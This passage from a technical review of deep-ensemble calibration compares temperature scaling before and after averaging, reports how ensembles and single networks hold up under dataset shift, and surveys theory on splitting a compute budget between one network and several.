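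Another option is to divide every member's logits by one shared temperature before averaging, choosing the temperature that minimizes the ensemble's NLL. Rahaman and Thiery found that this worked about as well and left the members slightly overconfident but their average nearly calibrated. In the example, T = 0.5 would raise each model's confidence to 0.94, even though each is right only 80% of the time. An advantage of scaling after averaging is that it never changes the predicted class.

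Rahaman and Thiery also tried fitting the temperature on the training images, but the results were unsatisfactory. For most of the small datasets, they fitted it on only 50 held-out images, and the ECE of the corrected CIFAR-10 ensemble had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across different choices of those 50. Using the median of the members' probabilities, or dropping outlying members before averaging, did not consistently help.

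Lower temperatures raise confidence on every input, including unfamiliar ones. Rahaman and Thiery measured how far each CIFAR-10 test image was from the nearest training image, using features that a separate network had learned without labels. Accuracy minus confidence fell as the distance grew, so a correction that suits typical images may leave the most unusual ones overconfident. In their one test on corrupted images, which had added noise, correcting after averaging still reduced the ensemble's ECE from 15.1% to 1.7%, compared with 6.6% for its members. Roschewitz and colleagues instead advise calibrating before averaging when the data shift.

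### Tuning for the ensemble as a whole

In their comparison of tuning single networks with tuning the whole ensemble, Fredsgaard and Schmidt also measured calibration. They used ensembles of four networks for CIFAR-10 and for classifying chemical compounds, and of eight for news articles and for predicting forest types. They applied temperatures before averaging, and a separate check confirmed that one shared temperature gave nearly the same results before or after. With 5% of the data held out, the ECEs were, in percent:

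| Task | Members | Members, own temperatures | Ensemble | Ensemble of the scaled members | Ensemble, one shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| News articles | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Forest types | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chemical compounds | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

On news articles, separate temperatures more than halved the members' ECE but doubled the ensemble's. A shared temperature avoided this increase but clearly improved on the unscaled ensemble only on CIFAR-10. For the chemical compounds, 5% of the data was only about 160 examples, and every kind of scaling made calibration worse. With 1%, or about 33 compounds, the shared temperature raised the ensemble's ECE from 3.4% to 8.4%, so a badly estimated temperature can be worse than none.

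Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found that ensembles tended to need less weight decay than single networks. On CIFAR-10, the best setting for the ensemble was a quarter lower than for one network, and using it cut the ECE from 0.9% to 0.6%. On the compounds, the ensemble's best setting cut the error rate from 19.2% to 18.5% without changing the ECE. On forest types, it reduced errors slightly but raised the ECE from 0.1% to 0.4%. On news articles, the same setting was best for the ensemble and the single network.

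Without weight decay, the members became much more overconfident, and averaging helped on all four tasks. It cut the ECE from 10.3% to 2.9% on news articles and from 5.8% to 1.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 14.3% to 10.5% on the compounds. Averaging therefore does not always remove severe overconfidence.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped training all ensemble members together, based on the NLL of the averaged prediction. The members trained longer than when each stopped on its own. Individually they generally had worse NLL and ECE, but the ensemble had a lower error rate and NLL on all four tasks. Its ECE improved on three tasks and stayed about the same on the compounds task.

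Adding a shared temperature after this kind of early stopping made little difference. The NLL fell from 0.223 to 0.213 on CIFAR-10 and changed by less than 0.003 on the other tasks. Stopping at the right time for the ensemble seems to leave its members overconfident by about the amount that averaging removes.

### What averaging still guarantees

By Jensen's inequality, the NLL and Brier score of an ensemble are never worse than the averages for its members, whether or not the members are calibrated. In the example with the two clues, the average is worse calibrated than either model but has better scores:

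| | Each model | Average | Average with T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (%) | 0 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Brier score, one class | 0.160 | 0.131 | 0.118 |
| NLL | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Averaging the two models separates the photographs on which the clues agree from those on which they disagree, which neither model can do alone. This raises resolution by much more than the resulting underconfidence raises the reliability error. Temperature scaling then removes the reliability error without reducing resolution.

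An ensemble's ECE can be higher than the average ECE of its members. Its NLL can also be higher than that of a single member with a fitted temperature, if the members are overconfident and nearly identical.

An ensemble may not be worth the extra compute for someone who only needs a low ECE. In the full CIFAR-100 test, single networks, each scaled with its own temperature, had an ECE of 2.1%, compared with 3.4% for the best-calibrated ensemble. The ensemble was 7.6 points more accurate and had a 28% lower NLL.

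## Which methods stay calibrated when the data shift

On data like the training set, temperature scaling gives a single network a low ECE with almost no extra computation. The main reason to train several networks is therefore to stay calibrated when the data shift, since developers seldom have labels from the shifted data to fit a new temperature. Much of the evidence comes from a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, who compared seven methods on six datasets. Their networks are now old, but later studies still follow their design.

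### Eighty versions of the same photographs

The seven methods were an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, dropout before the last layer only, an ensemble of ten networks, and two forms of variational inference, one with random weights in many layers and the other with random weights only in the last. Variational inference gives each random weight a mean and a variance instead of one value, and averages the predictions from random draws of the weights.

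On ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues trained every method on clean photographs and also fitted the temperature on clean ones. They then tested on 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which gives 80 values of the ECE for each method. A quarter of the corruptions gave an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter gave one above the upper quartile:

| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ECE, lower quartile (%) | ECE, median (%) | ECE, upper quartile (%) | Brier score, median |
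|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 0.754 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 0.723 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 0.766 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling removed 29% of the single network's ECE at the median but only 21% at the upper quartile. Dropout removed 58% at the median and 34% at the upper quartile. The ensemble removed about two thirds in both cases, so its lead over the methods that need less training was largest on the worst corruptions. Dropout was better calibrated than the single network but had a worse Brier score, which suggests it separated the classes less well.

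The smaller networks that Ovadia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 give a less one-sided picture:

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | ECE, lower quartile (%) | ECE, median (%) | ECE, upper quartile (%) | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 0.425 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 0.392 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 0.349 |
| Variational inference | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 | 0.363 |
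| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 0.299 |

The ensemble had the best Brier score throughout, but it clearly led in ECE only at the upper quartile. At the median it was practically tied with dropout, and at the lower quartile both dropout and temperature scaling had a lower ECE. Averaging may have left the ensemble slightly underconfident on the milder corruptions. Ovadia and colleagues fitted a temperature to the single network but not to the ensemble.

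Even the best method can be poorly calibrated when the shift is severe. On the strongest CIFAR-10 corruptions, the ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues tested in 2026 had an ECE of 20.6% and an accuracy of 57.5%, so its average confidence was probably close to 78%.

The ensemble also separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones best. Zamyatin and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with house numbers and set a threshold that classified 95% of one kind correctly. At that threshold, the ensemble misclassified 20% of the other kind, compared with about 32% for a single network and for dropout, and 30% for BatchEnsemble. In the 2019 benchmark, temperature scaling gave house numbers the highest entropy of any method. But a high temperature also raises the entropy of familiar images, so this alone does not make the two kinds easier to separate.

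### Digits, adverts and text

Variational inference had its best result on MNIST's handwritten digits, which Ovadia and colleagues rotated or shifted sideways by increasing amounts. It was the least accurate method on the original digits but had the best Brier score by a wide margin on badly distorted ones. It scored well there because it was the least confident method and was seldom wrong when highly confident.

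Variational inference's success on MNIST did not carry over to larger problems. To make it work on CIFAR-10, the researchers had to remove batch normalisation and restrict the random weights to one layer in each block. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet. They conclude that the methods' rankings on MNIST do not reflect their rankings on other datasets. This is a reason to discount the many small studies that use only digits.

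The Criteo dataset, with 37 million records of online adverts, produced a different exception. The task is to predict whether a user clicks, which happens about a quarter of the time. Categories on the web come and go, and Ovadia and colleagues imitated this by replacing the values of the category fields with random ones, with a probability that they raised in steps. The medians over these steps were:

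| Criteo | ECE (%) | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 9.7 | 0.385 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.3 | 0.391 | 0.829 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.5 | 0.373 | 0.577 |
| Variational inference | 25.4 | 0.512 | 7.479 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 10.0 | 0.366 | 0.552 |

Dropout had the lowest ECE, and the ensemble's ECE was no better than a single network's. The ensemble had the best median Brier score and NLL, but dropout had a better Brier score when more than 60% of the values were random.

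The ensemble had a better reliability term in the Brier score than the other methods over most of the range, but its ECE was only average. These two measures of calibration can differ because reliability squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a method with many small gaps can do well on reliability and still have an average ECE.

Temperature scaling was worse than no correction on all three measures. The fitted temperature was probably below 1. If a network is slightly underconfident on familiar data, temperature scaling raises its confidence, which worsens calibration once accuracy falls.

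Many inputs in the text and DNA tests belonged to none of the classes the models were trained on, so Ovadia and colleagues measured accuracy above a confidence threshold instead of ECE. They trained a text classifier on ten of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then added posts on the other ten topics or sentences from an unrelated collection to the test data. The ensemble clearly did best. Networks with dropout or random weights in only the last layer did worse than the ordinary network and gave more wrong answers at high confidence.

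The DNA task had ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. The ensemble was again the best method, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Newer tests on tabular data suggest that the advantage of ensembles depends on whether the shift makes the members disagree. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tests several methods on small tabular datasets with a shift towards extreme values. On a breast cancer dataset, all the methods tied on ECE, and BatchEnsemble had the best NLL. The shift caused little or no increase in epistemic uncertainty, so there was little to gain from averaging the members' predictions.

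In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, the rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its errors was 0.83 under a strong shift, but only about 0.04 under moderate and mild shifts.

### New hospitals, cameras and continents

Roschewitz and colleagues tested on natural shifts instead of artificial corruptions. Besides the mammograms, tissue slides and wildlife pictures, their eight tasks included

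- chest X-rays from a second medical database
- eye photographs from France and India, for networks trained on American ones
- subtypes of animals and objects that were missing from the training data, in two datasets
- drawings and paintings, for networks trained on photographs.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 240 of their 420 networks from random weights, using six designs. They fine-tuned the other 180 from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on a broad collection of images. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on the new task.

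They then built ensembles of three classifiers drawn at random from this pool, keeping fine-tuned networks apart from those trained from scratch. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, these could differ in design as well as random seed, so their predictions probably varied more. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever recalibration method was used, and their Brier scores improved even more. The researchers also cite a 2023 comparison by Florian Seligmann's group, in which ensembling made calibration more robust than any single Bayesian method did.

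Adding a few unrelated images to the held-out data, which had helped single networks under shift, often worsened the calibration of ensembles. This happened on shifted data for the eye photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, and even more so on familiar data. Averaging and unrelated images both lower confidence, so combining them probably lowers it too far.

Special training losses have a similar drawback. Without recalibration, ensembles whose members had trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation were better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks, but worse calibrated on familiar data on five of them.

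Networks fine-tuned from a foundation model were consistently better calibrated on shifted data than networks trained from scratch, even when the latter used an input-dependent temperature fitted with unrelated images. To check whether size was the reason, the researchers compared two vision transformers of the same design and size, one trained from scratch and one fine-tuned from the foundation model DINOv2. The fine-tuned one was better calibrated. Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Ensembles of fine-tuned networks gave the best results.

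### Scaling before or after averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fitting a temperature to each ensemble member and then averaging the predictions. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then fitting a single temperature. Rahaman and Thiery's advice comes mainly from experiments with small training sets and test images similar to the training images. The difference between the two groups' test data is enough to explain the disagreement.

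In the earlier example, two calibrated models sort photographs of cats and dogs, one by the ears and the other by the tail, each with a confidence of 0.8. Temperature scaling each model separately changes nothing because both are already calibrated. When they agree, their average confidence therefore stays at 0.8, although they are right 94% of the time. Fitting a temperature after averaging raises the 0.8 to 0.94.

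Now suppose that fog makes the clues less reliable, while the models stay as confident as before:

| How often each clue is right | Accuracy when the models agree | ECE, scaled before averaging | ECE, scaled after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 9.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 90% | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| 70% | 84% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 65% | 78% | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 15.0% | 22.1% |

Scaling after averaging is exactly calibrated on clear photographs, and it has the lower ECE until each clue is right only about 72% of the time. Below that accuracy, scaling before averaging has the lower ECE, because it leaves the average underconfident on clear photographs, which provides a safety margin when accuracy drops. If the fog is so thick that the clues are worthless, this margin is much too small and both orders are badly calibrated.

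Roschewitz and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Scaling the members before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on the shifted test sets, though scaling after averaging gave a lower ECE on familiar data in five of the eight tasks. They prefer scaling first because it gives the better balance between calibration on shifted and familiar data.

Fitting a separate temperature to each ensemble member's predictions keeps the safety margin, but fitting a single temperature to the ensemble's predictions removes it, whether that temperature is applied before or after averaging.

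Rahaman and Thiery's one test on corrupted images seems to contradict the advice for shifted data, because scaling after averaging greatly reduced the ensemble's ECE there. But the added noise was mild, and the ensemble still classified 65% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 71% of the clean ones. The members were also already underconfident because they had been trained with strong mixup. Rahaman and Thiery compared the result with an uncorrected ensemble, not with one whose members they had scaled first.

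An ensemble can still be less certain on unfamiliar inputs after scaling raises its confidence. Rahaman and Thiery tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images from classes they had not learned. The plain ensemble's median entropy was 0.36 higher on these images than on familiar ones, and the difference grew to 0.52 after scaling.

When the members are well calibrated but the ensemble is underconfident, as in the top row of the table, the natural remedy is temperature scaling after averaging. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) describes ensembles that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Averaging made these ensembles underconfident, especially for forecasts up to five months ahead, so they had a higher ECE than almost all of their members. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble corrected this.

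Wu and Gales proposed an intermediate solution that divides the ensemble's predictions into several regions, each with its own temperature. This could raise confidence where the members agree and leave it unchanged where they disagree. But the temperatures would still be fitted to familiar data, which provides no direct information about the shift.

A developer who expects the data to stay the same should therefore apply temperature scaling after averaging the members' predictions, and one who expects a substantial shift should scale the members before averaging. If labelled examples from the new setting are available, fitting the ensemble's temperature to them would be better than following either rule.

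### One fixed network under several classifiers

An ensemble loses confidence on unfamiliar data only if its members disagree there. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a common arrangement that allows little disagreement. The study used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, with fixed weights. Eight had trained on satellite or aerial images, seven had trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random features. For each of four classification tasks on satellite and aerial images, the researchers trained a single linear layer, called a probe, on top of each encoder.

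They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels. On clean images, the trained encoders had an average ECE of 3% to 4%, whichever kind of image they had trained on. At the third level of cloud, the average accuracy of all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and the ECE rose to 40.0% for the satellite encoders and 24.1% for the general ones.

Temperature scaling left these figures almost unchanged, at 40.3% and 25.1%. This is expected when a classifier is well calibrated on clean data, because the fitted temperature is then close to 1 and changes the predicted probabilities very little. The 2019 networks were already overconfident on clean photographs, so their temperatures were probably above 1 and improved calibration somewhat on corrupted photographs too. As networks become better calibrated on familiar data, temperature scaling will help less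 under shift.

Ensembles of five probes reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) somewhat at the third level of cloud, but most of it remained. For the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.9 percentage points at the first level and 2.6 at the third, but raised it by 2.7 at the fifth.

This is weak evidence against deep ensembles, because the five members shared everything except the last layer. If the encoder loses the information that distinguishes a field from a forest under cloud, all five probes lose it. Training a linear layer on fixed features is also a convex problem, without separate minima for different seeds to reach, so the probes tend to end up close to one another. Five separately trained encoders might do better, but few users of such models could afford to train them.

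Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, similar to the last layer of SNGP. Under heavy cloud, it had about the same accuracy as the linear layer and roughly half the ECE, but on clean images its ECE was 10.8%, compared with 3.6% for the linear layer. Like the unrelated images and the special losses, the Gaussian process improved calibration under shift but performed worse on familiar data.

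Their results also qualify the advice to start from a foundation model. The satellite encoders had a higher average ECE than the general ones for every type and level of corruption, even though the test images were of the kind the satellite encoders had trained on. The satellite encoders' features changed less when the images were corrupted, which may have kept the probe's confidence high while its accuracy fell. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across encoders, with at least one exception. Panopticon's features also changed little, but it was the least overconfident encoder.

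Testing on clean images did not help to identify the encoders that would stay calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again under the third level of cloud, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Ovadia and colleagues had likewise found in 2019 that better calibration on familiar data did not usually mean better calibration under shift. Few developers of satellite models would have noticed the problem, since none of the 152 papers on such models that Lehmann and colleagues examined reported a calibration measure.

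A common safeguard is to pass the least confident predictions to a person. On clean images, leaving out the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. This gain disappeared as the corruption grew, and for a few encoders accuracy fell slightly, because many of the wrong predictions were among the most confident. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using the encoder's features to detect the shift instead, for example by measuring their distance from the features of the training images.

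## Whether one larger network can replace an ensemble

Most tests that favour ensembles under dataset shift compare five or ten networks with one network of the same design. The ensemble uses several times as much computation and is also more accurate on data like the training data, so it may do better under shift only because it is a better classifier overall. Abe and colleagues tested this in 2022 by comparing ensembles with single networks that do equally well on such data.

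The researchers trained 13 ensembles themselves and also used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies. Their shifted data included corrupted images and new photographs. Some of the photographs came from CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built by repeating the procedures used to create CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks make more mistakes on these two datasets than on the original test images. Others came from CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet.

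### Disagreement when members are equally unsure

If ensemble members diverge on unfamiliar inputs because the training data constrain them less there, they should disagree more on a shifted image than on a familiar one, even when they are individually just as unsure about both. Abe and colleagues found almost no such difference, with variance differing by a few percentage points at most, and often not significantly. Because of this comparison, they doubt that members are true posterior samples.

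Average disagreement among ensemble members can rise under distribution shift. Suppose the variance of their predictions is 0.02 on easy images and 0.12 on hard ones, whether the images are familiar or shifted. If 10% of the familiar images are hard, the average variance is 0.03. If half of the shifted images are hard, it is 0.07. Disagreement more than doubles only because more images are hard, and the members' own probabilities already reflect that difficulty.

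A single network's probabilities give much the same information about likely errors as the disagreement among an ensemble's members, so a suitable single network could in principle produce probabilities as cautious as an ensemble's.

### A single network with the same score

An ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, a measure of how much they disagree. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement with the gain from a larger network. A single WideResNet-18-4, which is much wider than a ResNet-18, had the same Brier scores as an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

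The ensemble and the wide network also tended to improve on the same images. Their per-image gains over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because any better classifier has room to improve on images that the ResNet-18 gets badly wrong. But the gains were about as similar as one would expect for two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. An ensemble of four VGG-11 networks, an older design, also matched the wide network, with Brier scores of 0.093 on familiar images and 0.48 on CINIC-10.

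Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement among an ensemble's members on an image mostly indicates how much a larger network would improve the prediction for that image. Disagreement may therefore show where the network is too small. People who use it to choose which new data to label assume that it shows where the network lacks data.

The ensemble and the wide network scored equally, but the wide network probably needed more computing resources. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) describes it as four times as wide as each ensemble member. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wide network would have had about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18 and four times as many as the whole ensemble.

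### Robustness that accuracy does not explain

Rohan Taori and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on familiar data largely predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Across many networks, the two accuracies fall close to a line when plotted against each other. For example, if networks with 90% accuracy on familiar images get 70% on shifted ones, and those with 95% get 80%, a network with 92% should get about 74%. Taori and colleagues call a model effectively robust only if it does better than the line predicts.

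Abe and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on shifted images in the same way for ensembles as for single networks. For example, if averaging raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on familiar images and from 70% to 74% on shifted ones, switching to a single network with 92% accuracy on familiar images would bring the same gain on shifted ones. The coefficients of the two trend lines differed by at most 1%. The trend was less linear for NLL, but ensembles still did no better on shifted data than single networks with the same NLL on familiar data. The same was true of the Brier score.

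Ensembles that combined four different designs of similar accuracy gained no extra robustness, and neither did Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble or MIMO.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. A single network's ECE on familiar data poorly predicts its ECE on shifted data, so there is no trend line to compare ensembles with. Abe and colleagues instead used a related measure, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Ensembles again did no better than single networks with similar calibration on familiar data. But on ImageNet, the networks fell into two groups depending on their design, one well calibrated under shift and the other badly calibrated. A developer who replaces an ensemble with one larger network therefore has to choose its design carefully.

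### Finding the matching network

These results apply to a single network that already matches the ensemble on familiar data. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that finding and training such a network is not always straightforward. An ensemble needs only more copies of a network that already works, and Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network. They suggest that the choice may depend on the available budget.

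Enlarging a single network may not be enough to match an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues suspected in 2019 that their ensembles of ten networks did well only because they had more weights. They trained networks with twice as many filters, both with and without Monte Carlo dropout. Under medium to high dataset shift, the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original ones.

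The double-width networks were still smaller than the ensemble, since doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many as one network. Their results contradict Abe and colleagues only if the wider networks were as good as the ensemble on clean images. But they show that a developer cannot count on extra width to provide what an ensemble does. Guo and colleagues had already found that wider networks made fewer errors but were more overconfident, so a larger replacement may also need a higher temperature.

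### Forecasts of El Niño

The strongest evidence that disagreement among ensemble members adds something comes from outside image classification. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* describes ensembles of 100 ResNet-18s trained on climate simulations. Each network uses three months of data on sea-surface temperature, upper-ocean heat and wind to predict the state of the tropical Pacific for each of the next 24 months. The four possible states, which run from La Niña to El Niño, are equally common.

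Researchers trained one ensemble only on the simulated years 1850 to 1949 and tested it on years up to 2098 in a scenario with strong warming. From about 2040, the members' errors grew, and they disagreed more at every forecast length. The uncertainty each member predicted did not grow as much as its errors, and in forecasts more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly. A single network's probabilities would not have shown that those forecasts were getting worse, but the disagreement between members did.

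This conflicts with what Abe and colleagues found on photographs, probably because the amount of noise in the data differs. Most CIFAR-10 pictures have one clear label, so a network that is unsure about a picture usually has not learned enough. Conditions in the Pacific two years ahead are hard for anyone to predict, and the ensembles' accuracy at that range was as low as about 35% on familiar years, compared with 25% for guessing. In such forecasts, a network's uncertainty mainly reflects the randomness of the climate, and it can stay the same under conditions that were absent from the training data. Consistent with this, the members' individual uncertainty and their disagreement with each other rose together in short forecasts but moved in opposite directions in the longest ones.

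More training data also reduced disagreement, as one would expect if disagreement reflects missing knowledge. Members of an ensemble trained on the years up to 2098 disagreed less than members of one trained only up to 1949. But disagreement was an imperfect guide to the size of the errors. It grew most in short forecasts, while errors grew relatively more in forecasts five to ten months ahead.

Averaged over all forecast lengths, each ensemble did better than the best of its 100 members, so retraining one network with new seeds would not have replaced it. For forecasts up to three months ahead, the best member had a better NLL and Brier score than the ensemble until the researchers fitted temperatures to both. They did not train a larger network, so their results don't show whether one could have matched the ensemble. They cite 2025 work by Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang, who found that averaging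 overfitted networks gives benefits that enlarging one network does not, but it is unclear whether this holds for well-calibrated networks.

### The same budget, split or whole

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it for one large network or split it among several smaller ones. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared the two by the number of arithmetic operations per prediction. On CIFAR-10, eight narrow Wide ResNets reached 95% accuracy with 80 million operations, while one network four times as wide needed 150 million to match them.

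On ImageNet, the answer depended on the size of the networks. The researchers tested EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. Ensembles of B0s were far less efficient than a single B1, but two B3s were more accurate than one B4 and needed fewer operations. The researchers left out the special image distortions used in the original EfficientNet training, partly to make overfitting easier to see. This may have favoured ensembles, since large networks overfit more. They measured accuracy but not calibration.

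*Wisdom of Committees* (2020) also reports that ensembles were more efficient than the largest EfficientNets and ResNets, but that single networks were more efficient when the computation budget was small. Ensembles often took much less computation to train than equally accurate single networks.

The size of the budget matters because averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from one training run to the next. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derive this for the NLL. Let μ be the average probability that networks of one design give the true class of an image, and σ² its variance over random seeds. The average of n networks then has the same mean μ but a variance of σ²/n. Approximating the logarithm near μ gives

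expected NLL of n networks ≈ −log μ + σ² / (2μ²n)

If networks give the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 with equal chance, μ is 0.6 and σ² is 0.06. The formula gives an NLL of 0.59 for one network (the exact value is 0.61) and 0.53 for an ensemble of five. Adding more networks can't lower the NLL below −log μ, which is 0.51 here and can only be reduced by using a better network.

Enlarging a network helps most when it is small, because a small network has a low μ on many images, and helps less and less as it grows. For VGG networks on CIFAR-100, Lobacheva and colleagues found that the gap between one network's NLL and its limit was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so halving the gap took about four times as many weights. Using four networks instead of one cut the removable part of the NLL to about a quarter. The researchers fitted a temperature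 in every case; without one, the NLL of a single network sometimes rose with size before falling again.

*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compares one large network with an ensemble of smaller ones that has the same total number of weights. One standard WideResNet-28-10, with 36.8 million weights, reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while an ensemble of sixteen networks a quarter as wide reached 82.5%. Splitting the weights this way also improved the NLL after temperature scaling, and it helped on CIFAR-10 and in German-to-English translation. A single network did better only at the smallest budgets.

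Poor tuning of the large network could have produced the ensemble's advantage, since big networks need more regularisation. Tuning shifted the best split towards fewer, larger members, but the advantage remained when Chirkova and colleagues searched more thoroughly for good settings. They chose those settings for single networks, so tuning for the whole ensemble might have favoured splitting even more.

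The best split between network size and number of networks depends on the design and the budget, but it can be found without training every combination. Lobacheva and colleagues trained six networks of each size, measured ensembles of one to four, and fitted curves to the results to predict how larger ensembles would perform. The predicted split was usually the best or second best. They also found that the largest WideResNets gained less from ensembling, either because they needed more regularisation or because wide networks differ less from one another.

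These comparisons used test images similar to the training images. The closest comparison on shifted data is by Havasi and colleagues, who found that four half-width networks were much better calibrated on corrupted images than one full-width network. They did not fit a temperature, and doing so would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Theory for very large networks

The theory mostly supports Abe and colleagues. It uses random-feature models, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the last layer. These models are simple enough to analyse exactly, but unlike real networks, they cannot learn new features.

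Dern and colleagues study models that predict a number and have more random features than training examples, so they can fit the training data perfectly. They prove that, with no penalty on the weights, the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model at every input. The ensemble therefore has no special advantage on unfamiliar inputs. With a small penalty, the predictions differ slightly, by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

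The reason is that each model's prediction equals that of the infinitely wide model plus a random error that averages to zero. Averaging M models divides the variance of this error by M, and making one model M times as wide has about the same effect. If the features follow a normal distribution, the variance at a given input is proportional to

1 / (D − N − 1)

where D is the number of features and N the number of training examples. Take 100 examples and a budget of 5,000 features. Five models with 1,000 features each have an ensemble variance proportional to 1/(5 × 899), or 1/4,495. One model with all 5,000 features has 1/4,899, which is only 8% lower. With a budget of 1,000 features, five models get 200 each, and the variance of the single model is 45% lower. Splitting is therefore nearly free when every member has far more features than examples, and expensive when it does not.

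Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, prove that when the penalty on the weights is tuned optimally, a single random-feature model has a lower expected error than any ensemble with the same total number of features, and that the error rises with the number of models. They confirmed this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. For models with fewer features than examples, their formula predicts that a hundredfold increase in the total number of features cuts the error on this task by about 37% if it all goes into one model, but by about 21% if the number of models and the size of each both grow tenfold. Ensembles came close to the best error over a wider range of penalties, so they may be safer when careful tuning is impossible.

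This seems to contradict the CIFAR-100 result, in which sixteen narrow networks beat a wide one. Ruben and colleagues suggest that such exceptions come from poor tuning or from feature learning. The ensemble's advantage survived better tuning, so feature learning, which the theory leaves out, is the more likely explanation. By contrast, when Dern and colleagues trained small networks to predict house prices from 12,000 examples, ensembles and single networks with the same number of weights had nearly the same error.

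Dern and colleagues also prove that the variance among members equals the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. The variance therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the network were made wider, as Abe and colleagues had inferred from experiments on photographs. With normally distributed features, the variance is proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, which grows away from the training data, but with the features of an ordinary network it can differ substantially from that uncertainty. The El Niño forecasts show that disagreement among members can still be a useful warning of shift, though the theory doesn't guarantee this.

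### Training members to disagree

Forcing ensemble members to differ more has given disappointing results, even if disagreement is what makes averaging work. Dern and colleagues cite five papers, two of them by Abe's group, as evidence that classic methods of increasing diversity, such as bagging, can harm deep ensembles. The same methods nearly always help ensembles of small models.

Training the members of an ensemble to disagree can make its predictions worse. If four members each give the correct class, out of two, a probability of 0.95, the ensemble's Brier score is 0.005. If training then lowers one member's probability to 0.35 to make it differ from the others, the variance rises from zero to 0.135, but the members' average Brier score rises from 0.005 to 0.215. The ensemble's score is the difference, 0.08, which is 16 times as bad as before. On an image that all the members get right,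 disagreement can only come from making some of them worse. Disagreement helps on images that all the members would otherwise get wrong, but there are few of these in training because large networks classify nearly all their training images correctly.

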